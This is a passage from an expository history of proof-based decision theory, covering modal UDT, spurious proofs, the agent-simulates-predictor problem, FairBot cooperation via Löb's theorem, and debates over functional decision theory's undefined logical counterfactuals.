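But this stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, which takes a still larger n to solve. Every problem has an n that is large enough, but no single n is large enough for all of them. The agent's builder has to choose n in advance and can't be sure it will be large enough. If the problem is known, choosing a larger n than necessary does no harm, since any n above a sufficient one also works. The builder could even find a sufficient n by computing the problem's table on the chain of levels, but would then already know the best action.

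The theorem also assumes that formulas of GL can describe the problem, with finitely many actions and outcomes and no chance events. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent can identify the best action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome, and that such a proof may not exist if other agents are trying to prove what this agent will do.

### Another agent, or another action?

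In the theorem, an outcome is best if no other agent would have got a better one in the same situation. One could also ask whether the *same* agent would have got a better outcome by acting differently. In *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), Fallenstein says that the second question "seems to be what we really care about". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran considered both questions with Soares and Fallenstein during a two-day visit to MIRI. They chose to compare agents because it looked easier, and soon had the first version of the optimality theorem, for agents with a limit on proof length.

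The evil problem shows how much the two questions differ. Another agent could have gone right and got 10. But the world contains a copy of modal UDT, and PA proves that the copy does whatever modal UDT does. If modal UDT had gone right, the copy would have too, and the payoff would still have been 5, so the agent made no mistake given its own options.

Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem also separates them. Suppose the predictor runs a built-in copy of modal UDT, whoever the player is. Modal UDT proves that the copy matches it, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A different player could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, because the predictor would still run modal UDT and fill the second box. By the theorem's standard, then, $1,000,000 is not the best outcome. Yet most people who favor one-boxing would say modal UDT chose correctly, since it could not have taken both boxes and found the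 second one full.

To judge an agent by its own options, one needs to know what would have followed if that agent had acted differently. Fallenstein calls this a third-person counterfactual when someone other than the deciding agent considers it, and proposes a definition. For a given agent and world, action a leads to outcome u if

1. PA proves A() = a → U() = u, and
2. PA does not prove A() ≠ a.

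The second condition excludes spurious proofs. The definition gives no answer if PA proves that the agent won't take the action, or if PA can't prove which outcome the action leads to. For the program that always returns Low, the definition therefore gives no outcome for Med, instead of the wrong payoff of 3 that a plain proof search finds.

On the chain, an action leads to an outcome if the agent takes the action at one or more levels and gets that outcome at every one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the counterfactual "if it had defected, it would have got 1" has content because the agent defects at level 1. That level describes a situation in which PA proves its own inconsistency, which is impossible, but PA can't rule it out. The counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of proof system. PA with the axiom ¬□□⊥ proves that the agent cooperates, so a definition that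 used this system would give no answer about defecting.

Fallenstein calls the agent and its world "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. Modal UDT then takes an action with the best of these outcomes. Its search can't stop at anything better, because a better provable outcome would contradict the one the action leads to, and it stops at the best action at the latest. The 5-and-10 problem isn't fully informative for an agent that considers the $10 first, since PA proves that this agent won't take the $5. Fallenstein therefore adds the case where some action provably leads to the best outcome on the list, and the agent is sure to get that outcome in this case.

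The result is almost immediate, because modal UDT chooses using nearly the same implications that are used in the definition to evaluate its choice. Fallenstein calls the result "rather trivial" and values the definition mainly as a way to say exactly where the agent goes wrong. In some fully informative problems, the definition itself gives an intuitively wrong answer, and modal UDT gives the same one.

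One commenter proposed letting the definition use any true axiom φ that leaves the action undecided, so that a stronger system could prove outcomes that PA can't. By the argument about levels, it is enough to consider the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥. Fallenstein thought this suggested an agent that tries PA first and moves to stronger systems, up to a fixed limit, when PA can't prove what some action leads to.

Even a perfect definition of this kind would cover only the actions of agents. A reader of Slepnev's post therefore objected to the name "logical causality", which suggests an account of any mathematical supposition, such as what would follow if π were 3. The method gives no useful answer in that case, because PA can refute the supposition.

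### A program that checks the proofs

Barasz and colleagues had checked their results with a program, written by Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff, that calculates how two agents described in GL play against each other. Fallenstein's November 2014 primer left open whether the same techniques would work for modal UDT. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to handle modal UDT.

The new code is in the programming language Haskell, which allows definitions to be written close to their mathematical form. Modal UDT takes only a few lines, which follow the informal description almost word for word. They loop over outcomes and, for each outcome, over actions, testing whether the implication is provable. The user supplies the world, the default action and a number that sets how strong a consistency axiom the agent may use. The program evaluates the formulas and returns the agent's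 action. Because the definition is so short, it is easy to change a detail, such as the order of the search, and see the effect.

Fallenstein and Soares tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box only if it can *prove* that the agent will take one box. They believed they had already solved this problem on a whiteboard, but the program gave a different answer, that modal UDT takes its default action. When they rechecked their proof, they found a mistake, and the corrected proof matched the program's answer.

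## 2011 to 2016: Predictors and opponents that also search for proofs

When the predictor fills the second box only on a proof in PA that the agent takes one box, a program that consists only of an instruction to return 1 gets the million, because the proof is trivial. Modal UDT doesn't get it, and the chain of levels shows why. If the agent considers one box before both, the levels look like this:

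| Level | Second box | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | both | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | both | 1,000 |
| 3 | empty | one box | 0 |
| 4 and above | empty | its default | 0 or 1,000 |

At level 0 everything is provable, so the agent acts on the first question it asks, whether one box yields 1,001,000, and takes one box. At level 1 it takes both boxes, because the implication "both boxes yield 1,001,000" is vacuously true at level 0. That implication is also true at level 1, so the agent takes both again at level 2, but the predictor no longer has a proof of one-boxing and the box is empty. At level 3 the agent takes one box because of what that yielded at level 0, and gets nothing. From level 4 on, every implication it could act on is false at some lower level, so it takes its default action.

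Making one-boxing the default doesn't help. The agent then takes one box, which is empty because PA can't prove that the agent one-boxes. PA can't prove this because the agent took both boxes at levels 1 and 2. Considering both boxes first doesn't help either. The only payoff the agent can then prove is 0 for one box, so it takes one box and gets 0. The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't apply because the problem isn't extensional.

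No agent whose choice depends only on what PA can prove does well with every predictor of this kind. Suppose the agent gets a reward in one world if PA proves that it goes left, and in another if PA proves that it goes right. At level 0 every proof search succeeds, so the agent does the same thing in both worlds. PA proves only what is true at every level, so it can't prove "left" in one world and "right" in the other.

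A stronger predictor might seem to be the answer. Write PA+n for PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so that PA+100, for example, ignores the lowest hundred levels. One might expect PA+n to predict any modal agent that makes far fewer than n searches. The natural test is "escalating" modal UDT, which uses PA for its first search, PA+1 for its second, and so on, so that later searches can take into account that earlier ones failed. But PA+n can't predict this agent in the following world, however large n is:

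```
U():
    if A() = right, return 5
    if A() = left:
        return 10 if PA+n proves A() = right, otherwise 0
```

Up to level n, the predictor has no levels to check, so its proof counts as existing. Going left yields 10, and the agent goes left. At level n + 1, the predictor must check level n, where the agent went left, so it no longer has a proof and going left yields 0. This affects the agent's own proofs one level later, and the agent goes right from level n + 2 on. So the agent does go right, but PA+n can't prove it.

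Correct prediction isn't enough for success either. If one swaps the 10 and the 0 in this program, PA+n does prove that the agent goes right, and the agent gets 5, while a program that always goes left gets 10.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher had found a more troubling case, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev presented it in May 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name "agent simulates predictor". It is another version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it understands in general terms how such agents decide. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

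1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the second box.
2. Taking both yields 1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both in either case.
3. The predictor can work out step 2 without simulating anything, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
4. The agent finds that the box is empty, takes both, and gets 1,000.

An agent that couldn't run the predictor, but knew that it was accurate, would have taken one box and got 1,000,000.

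In 2015, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turned this story into a theorem about two proof searches. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to length N. The agent is modal UDT with an oracle for PA, so its axioms are weaker than the predictor's, but its search has no length limit.

The predictor's search is finite, so PA proves how it ends. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields 1,001,000, the first payoff the agent checks. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields 1,000. In that case PA can't prove that either action yields more, because the agent would act on the proof and make its conclusion false. So the agent takes both boxes whatever the prediction. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

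The result changes if the predictor and agent swap methods, so that the predictor searches all proofs in PA and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. ZFC proves that any prediction proved in PA is true. It also proves that PA can always prove what this agent will do, because the agent halts within a known number of steps and each step can be checked in PA. The agent can therefore prove that the second box is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million.

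*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* proves the same two results without limiting proof length, by giving one side a halting oracle and the other a more powerful oracle, so the failure doesn't depend on a particular choice of limit. The agent fails when it can compute the prediction, and succeeds when it can only prove that the prediction will be right.

### Would a better conditional help?

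PA proves that taking one box yields 0 by computing what is in the box, so the proof behind this failure isn't spurious. PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take one box, because such a proof would imply that one box yields 1,001,000, and the agent would have acted on that. The implication that one box yields 0 therefore passes Fallenstein's test for a third-person counterfactual, and the chicken rule isn't triggered. Even an agent that could perfectly separate serious implications from spurious ones might accept this one.

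The agent goes wrong by settling the prediction before it compares its actions. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes thinking longer as "a kind of updating", which updateless decision theory is supposed to avoid. The agent is in much the same position as a player who can see inside the boxes. Under Dai's theory, that player should choose as if it hadn't yet looked, but the theory has no corresponding rule for facts the agent has calculated. Soares and Fallenstein likewise treat choosing a policy in advance and the theory of logical counterfactuals as two separate insights.

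Deciding earlier can work, for example when the predictor has limited time and fills the box if it proves in PA+1 that the agent will one-box, and the agent stops after a much shorter search in PA. The agent can then reason that if it takes one box, a short proof of this exists, the predictor will find it, and the box will be full. But an agent that always stops early will do badly on problems where thinking longer helps. An agent that chooses when to stop would have to stop early enough that the predictor can still follow its reasoning, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. Such a point is unlikely to exist because of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

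The conditional may be to blame after all. The agent's own action is also a computable fact, yet the agent treats it as open. A good enough conditional might also let the prediction vary with the action, even after the agent has worked out what the prediction is. On this view, the agent's mistake is to hold the prediction fixed, much as a causal decision theorist holds fixed the money in the box. This seems to describe correctly what the agent should do, but the conditional would have to do much more than exclude spurious proofs. It would have to override an implication that the agent has proved without relying on a false antecedent.

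A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* defended the agent, pointing out that PA can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so two-boxing may be the right choice given what the agent knows. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields 0 but doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000, since one might expect PA to prove both or neither.

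Others doubt that the problem is fair. The predictor can follow only agents below a certain complexity, so the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision. In the discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Slepnev, who had defined three classes of fair problem, agreed that this one didn't seem fair and fitted none of them. Another participant imagined a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually recognize any consistent policy, whatever code produced it, so only the policy would matter.

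The problem is worth taking seriously mainly because it resembles bargaining. In a game described in the same discussion, a human and a powerful updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand the agent in detail but knows that it predicts well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9, so its superior foresight leaves it with $1 while the human gets $9.

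### Two attempted repairs

Nesov proposed in 2012 to extend the chicken rule to the predictor. In this setup, the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent first runs a short search for a proof that the box is full, and takes both boxes at once if it finds one. Taking both boxes would refute the predictor's proof, so in a sound system the short search never finds a proof that the box is full. The agent may still be able to prove that the box is full *if* it takes one box, and it may be simple enough at that stage for the predictor to prove the same.

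Dai objected that an agent searching all proofs up to some length must eventually reach the one that simulates the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent would decide long before then. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents that it should keep unpredictable. Nesov suggested that it might treat all sorts of facts this way, but he left this as an open problem, along with proving that both sides would settle on one box.

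Another approach makes the agent account for its own running time. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. An agent with a halting oracle can solve this easily, since the oracle answers at once and the agent needs few steps. An ordinary program that searches for proofs may not finish in time, even if N is very large. Suppose N is a random number of 1,000 binary digits. The predictor's code contains N, so it is at least about 1,000 bits long, and so is any proof that quotes it. An exhaustive search would go through roughly 2^1000 candidates to reach such a proof, which is about N, the number of steps allowed.

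The search can succeed if N is large but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. The agent looks for proofs of what follows if it both returns a certain action and finishes within a certain time. If it finds a suitable proof early enough, it returns the action in time and so makes both conditions true. This extends Nesov's idea of control from what a program returns to how long it runs. The method works only when N exceeds a bound that grows extremely fast with the length of the proof. A program that returns 1 immediately doesn't need N to be that large.

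### FairBot and the proof that it cooperates with itself

Proof search is much more successful in a prisoner's dilemma where each program can read the other's source code. The economists and game theorists who first studied this setting already had a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. It therefore cooperates with itself and never with a defector, but it also defects against versions of itself that are written differently. For example, a version published in 1984 in the language of recursion theory and one published in 1988 in BASIC would defect against each other.

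Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves X(FairBot) = C, return C
    otherwise, return D
```

Here X is the opponent. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

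Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their code differs. Slepnev found the proof in 2012, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. From the two programs, PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
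3. Together these give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

So both searches succeed. Here, the kind of self-fulfilling proof that made an agent take $5 instead of $10 produces the best outcome the two players can reach together. Cooperation and defection are not symmetric, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. On the chain of levels, each FairBot cooperates at level 0, where everything is provable, and keeps cooperating as long as the other has cooperated at every lower level. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares this to Grim Trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the opponent defects, then never cooperates again.

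The argument doesn't use the details of the code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different formal systems. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, although the two systems contradict each other.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points instead of the 3 it could have had by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that this is a real fault. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital but hasn't, so it formally counts as a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

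A second program, PrudentBot, corrects this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove this, but PA+1 can, because its axioms include the consistency of PA. PrudentBot passes for the same reason, so it cooperates with both FairBot and itself. If it used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with itself.

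### Removing the oracle

These programs search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with a length limit to behave the same way, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved that they do. One such version, FairBot_k, checks only proofs shorter than k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do against each other, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Most expected both programs to search up to the limit and then defect.

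□_k P means that P has a proof of at most k characters, and p(k) stands for a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k".

**Bounded Löb's theorem (Critch 2016).** Suppose f(k) grows fast enough and PA proves, for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on how long it takes to prove, inside the system, that a given proof exists. Critch estimates that in a well-designed proof system the length of this second proof is roughly proportional to the length of the first, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

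The proof follows the one for the ordinary theorem but also counts the characters in each proof. It replaces the self-referring sentence L with a sentence L(k) for each k, equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than the logarithm of k but more slowly than f. The usual steps yield a single proof that L(k) holds for all large k. Turning this into a proof for a particular k only requires writing out k, which takes about log k characters. The number 10^100, for example, has only 333 binary digits. For large k the proof of L(k) therefore fits within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

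FairBot_k satisfies the theorem's condition with f(k) = k, because it cooperates whenever there is a proof of cooperation within its limit. So two FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. These programs don't need an oracle, but the computation required for the search still grows exponentially with k if they try every candidate proof.

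### Cooperation without a "would"

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and such a proof is reliable if the proof system is sound. It doesn't calculate what it would get by defecting, so it succeeds without any account of what would follow from an action it doesn't take. PrudentBot also considers how its opponent plays against another program, but that is still an ordinary mathematical fact, which one could check by running the game.

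Critch's discussion of causal decision theory shows the difference. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Since nothing one prints can affect the other, a causal theorist would say either could gain a point by printing D. But no program can get that point from a FairBot, because a sound FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that defects. One can show this by looking only at what pairs of programs actually do.

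The drawback is that FairBot doesn't choose its action by comparing payoffs. Its programmers knew that mutual cooperation was worth having and wrote the rule accordingly. In the game of chicken, no such rule is obvious. One commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* considered an agent that proves a lower bound on the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest bound. This agent cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. A human who understands this and trusts PA can drive straight. However fast its computer is, the agent proves that the human won't swerve, so it swerves.

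## 2015 to 2020: Functional decision theory and the conditional it leaves undefined

Unlike FairBot, an agent that compares its actions by their payoffs has to work out what would follow if it defected. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave the best-known general account of how such an agent should choose. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results.

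Functional decision theory (FDT) largely recommends the same actions that Slepnev's agent takes, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating with a copy and refusing blackmail. Unlike that agent, which is a program with every step defined, FDT is a formula that relies on a relation nobody has defined.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a rule that evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept. After observing x, an agent should take the action a that maximizes

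Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent took a. The three schools disagree only about the arrow. Evidential theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability. Causal theorists use Pearl's intervention on a graph of causes, written do(X = v) when it sets a variable X to the value v. If V is the utility the agent receives and E stands for expected value, the causal rule is to maximize

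E(V | do(action = a), observations = x).

In FDT, the agent supposes something about mathematics instead, namely that its decision function returns a. Yudkowsky and Soares first write this with an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's probabilities P to describe a scenario in which a given logical sentence holds:

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

They concede that "it's not clear how to define" such an operator. To get around this, they assume that the agent already has a graph G that shows how mathematical facts, physical events and everything else depend on one another. Pearl's operation then does the work, and the agent maximizes

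E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The agent's model therefore contains a variable for the agent's own output. This circularity is harmless because the agent needs only the variable's name, which quining supplies, and not its value. As in Dai's theory, the observation x only determines which output the agent is choosing.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that G should capture "subjunctive dependence". Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because both outputs depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. Both calculators might also be pink, but their colors aren't related in this way. If the Paris calculator's owner had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

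### Newcomb's problem with a node for the function

For Newcomb's problem, the graph looks like this, with each arrow pointing from a variable to something that depends on it:

```
decision function --> action ---------------------> payoff
decision function --> prediction --> second box --> payoff
```

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent sets the function's output to "one box", its action and the prediction both change. The second box is then full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent sets the output to "both", the second box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

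A causal agent intervenes on the action instead, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so it takes both boxes.

When an agent following FDT considers taking both boxes, it supposes that its function returns "both", and in the graph this changes the prediction as well. It therefore can't assume that the second box is full when it evaluates taking both, even if it foresees that it will take one box and so is nearly certain that the second box is full.

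The philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem shows how much depends on the graph. In this problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and, in 99% of cases, gives them a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer $1,000,000. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses whether to take a sure thousand, and a background factor determines whether the agent gets the million. Yet FDT recommends smoking, because its graph for this problem has no arrow from the decision function to the lesion.

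This is the answer most people want, but the formula didn't determine which graph should have the arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares included it in the predictor graph and left it out of the lesion graph, on the grounds that only the predictor reasons about the agent.

### What someone has to supply first

The formula can't produce a number until someone supplies a graph of logical dependence, a way to recognize the agent's function in other code, and a rule for how changing one mathematical fact changes others. Soares and Fallenstein had described these gaps in 2015, when they considered a graph-based version of UDT, and had grouped them into two obstacles.

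One obstacle is building the graph. Like a causal graph, a logical graph needs a single node for the agent, but it also requires separating algorithms from the machines that run them and finding every copy of the agent's algorithm. Finding copies isn't enough when another player's move only partly depends on the agent's algorithm. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In the right graph, the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. With this graph and the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. But nobody has a general procedure for deriving this graph from a description of the two players.

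The other obstacle remains even if every algorithm has its own node. When the agent changes the output of one algorithm, it needs to know which other outputs change with it. It is easy to tell whether a program's output changes if the program calls the agent and copies its move. It is much harder if the program never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, or if the program is another agent that relies on an imperfect model of the first agent.

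Both gaps were still open when the FDT papers appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Pearl explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but that no one has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and aren't sure that a graph like Pearl's can represent such dependence satisfactorily. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), adds that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar, since many predictors only approximate the agent. It concedes that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". *Operationalizing FDT*, an attempt to define the intervention more exactly, still lists how to construct the graph as an unanswered question.

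Soares and Levinstein think they can leave the matter open because any acceptable theory would make copies of the same function change together, which is enough for the cases they discuss. They also give a case without such a link, in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so a blue-eyed agent that follows FDT takes both boxes.

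Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be contradictory, and that people are fairly good at working out how others will predict them. This is some reason for hope, but the comparison with mathematicians is weak. A mathematician exploring a conjecture doesn't yet know that it is false, and normally stops on finding a refutation. A decision theory should also evaluate actions that the agent could prove it won't take.

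They also considered avoiding impossible suppositions. An agent could ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible, and then imitate the best function it finds. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the function the agent really uses. For the prediction to change, the agent must suppose that its real function behaves like the imagined one, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

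### What the proof-based agent needs instead

The proof-based agent also has to get its information from somewhere, but everything on its list has an exact definition:

| | FDT's formula | The proof-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the world | Probabilities and a graph of all relevant dependence | Source code of the world program |
| Description of the agent | A node for its decision function | Its own source code |
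| Copies of the agent | Whoever draws the graph must mark them | The agent finds them by proving that programs agree |
| What would follow from an action | An intervention on the node, with effects that the graph specifies | Implications that the formal system proves |
| Computation | Enough to evaluate the graph | A halting oracle, or a limit on proof length |

The fourth row shows why the proof-based agent is easier to state. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the world program is itself an algorithm that computes the agent's utility. Given a rule for what A() = a implies about every other algorithm, one could apply it directly to that program and would not need the graph. The proof-based agent uses the rules of ordinary logic, with material implication in place of the missing conditional. Material implication is already defined, so the rest of the agent takes only a few lines to state.

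Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents the relationship the same way. It writes the FDT formula with a symbol for "if this logical fact held, that outcome would follow" and describes two special ways of computing it. One uses a causal graph with added nodes for logical facts, and the other uses the supposition as a premise in a proof. It says that neither is complete. The proof method has "weird edge cases", and the graph method may not handle anything more complex than "run this exact algorithm in two different places".

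Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem, but they have no formal definition of a fair problem. In a footnote, they describe a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the FDT agent. They call it intuitively unfair to that agent, but don't know how to state the complaint in general terms. Fallenstein's evil problem is the same kind of game, but Fallenstein had a precise definition of fairness and could use it to prove that the problem is fair and that a stronger axiom solves it.

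The stand-in also has drawbacks. PA can't prove what a random opponent will do, so against the opponent that matches 80% of the time, the agent can't prove an exact payoff for either move. A programmer could fix this by having the world program return the average payoff, 1.6 or 1.4, but would have to write the probabilities into the program. FDT's formula already uses probabilities, and it works with an approximate model of the world. The proof-based agent needs the world's complete source code, which nobody has outside invented examples.

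### Dai and Soares on where the conditional should come from

The theory came mainly from Dai's work on UDT and from work at MIRI, but Dai and the MIRI researchers disagreed about how to fill the gap. Soares later said this was one reason the 2017 paper didn't use the name UDT. He recalled that Dai didn't endorse the paper's emphasis on causal-style graphs and declined to be listed as a co-author partly because of it.

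Dai hoped the conditional would come from ordinary conditional probability, applied by an agent that is uncertain about logic. To condition on "I take this action", an agent needs a formal meaning for "I". Dai thought treating "I" as an undefined term would lead to many problems, and replaced the sentence with "source code X outputs Y". This is a statement of logic, so an agent that knew all logical truths would give it probability 0 or 1, but an agent that hasn't worked out the answer can give it a probability in between and condition on it. If the agent also believes that another program probably agrees with X, conditioning on the output of X changes its beliefs about the other program too, without anyone having to draw an arrow between them.

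Soares preferred the graph, but tried to make the paper's formulas general enough to allow Dai's approach. In a footnote, the paper gives an evidential version of FDT and remarks that no one has defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

Soares and Fallenstein had already given a reason to distrust conditioning, even where it is defined. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray disturbed its hardware. If the agent conditions on taking the better action, it concludes that a cosmic ray has hit it and that it should pay a significant sum to be reset, so the better action looks worse than it is. A graph with no arrow from the decision to the cosmic ray avoids this mistake, as in the smoking lesion problem.

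The disagreement is therefore partly about which input an agent could more realistically be given. Dai's agent needs sensible probabilities for what accompanies an output it will never produce, while Soares's needs the right arrows in its graph. Conditioning is more attractive if a good theory of logical uncertainty would supply those probabilities anyway, since no comparable theory was in prospect for the arrows. But the cosmic ray example suggests that accurate probabilities alone might not be enough.

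### "A promissory note"

Academic philosophers raised the problem of the missing conditional as soon as they began to comment on FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz published his main objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Several concern FDT's verdicts, such as that an agent should refuse to pay a blackmailer. He also argues that the theory doesn't yet have definite verdicts, because "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions".

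In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, Schwarz writes, "FDT is doomed", since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would then be true that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square. The chicken rule protects the proof-based agent from this problem.

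Schwarz raises two further problems:

- An agent that supposes a false output presumably still believes the axioms of arithmetic, which rule that output out. Its beliefs then break the laws of probability, so it is doubtful that the standard theorems about expected utility apply to FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim.
- Suppose FDT really returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first problem, it is unclear whether it should still assume B′ in the second. If not, the agent might choose an action because of its advantages in some unrelated problem.

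Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is false of this agent but true of others. This might work for a predictor that examined the agent beforehand, since the predictor would have found a different kind of agent. It doesn't obviously work for a twin raised elsewhere. If one twin had been a different kind of agent, the other could have stayed the same, and the reason to cooperate would disappear.

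*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2019 essay posted on LessWrong, argues that a predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the player comes from. On the natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. The critic thinks most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this, so FDT usually gives up one-boxing, the answer that was supposed to motivate it. The critic calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" because it doesn't define the sense in which a prediction depends on a decision. A defender could say that the prediction does depend on the decision in these cases, but nobody can check without that definition.

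This criticism is fair about how incomplete the theory is, but it is weaker as an objection to the verdict, because Soares and Levinstein accept two-boxing in the similar case of eye color. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested the same reply to the critic, who answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

The essay also argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the calculators compute different functions, but if it means the opposite abroad, they compute the same one. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case, so which function it computes depends on how we interpret its symbols. If a predictor's simulation is like the foreign calculator, FDT's advice might depend on an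 arbitrary choice of interpretation.

A proof-based agent doesn't have to decide whether two programs are "the same", because it needs only the implication from its own output to its utility. If a predictor's program returns the agent's answer with the sign reversed, PA may be able to prove that, and the text of the world program determines what the predictor does with the result. However, this works because someone has already described the world as a program. The critic's question arises again when we ask which program correctly describes a piece of the physical world.

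### What philosophers say about impossible suppositions

Philosophers had been studying such conditionals for decades. The standard theory of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Roughly, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every counterpossible is trivially true, whatever B is.

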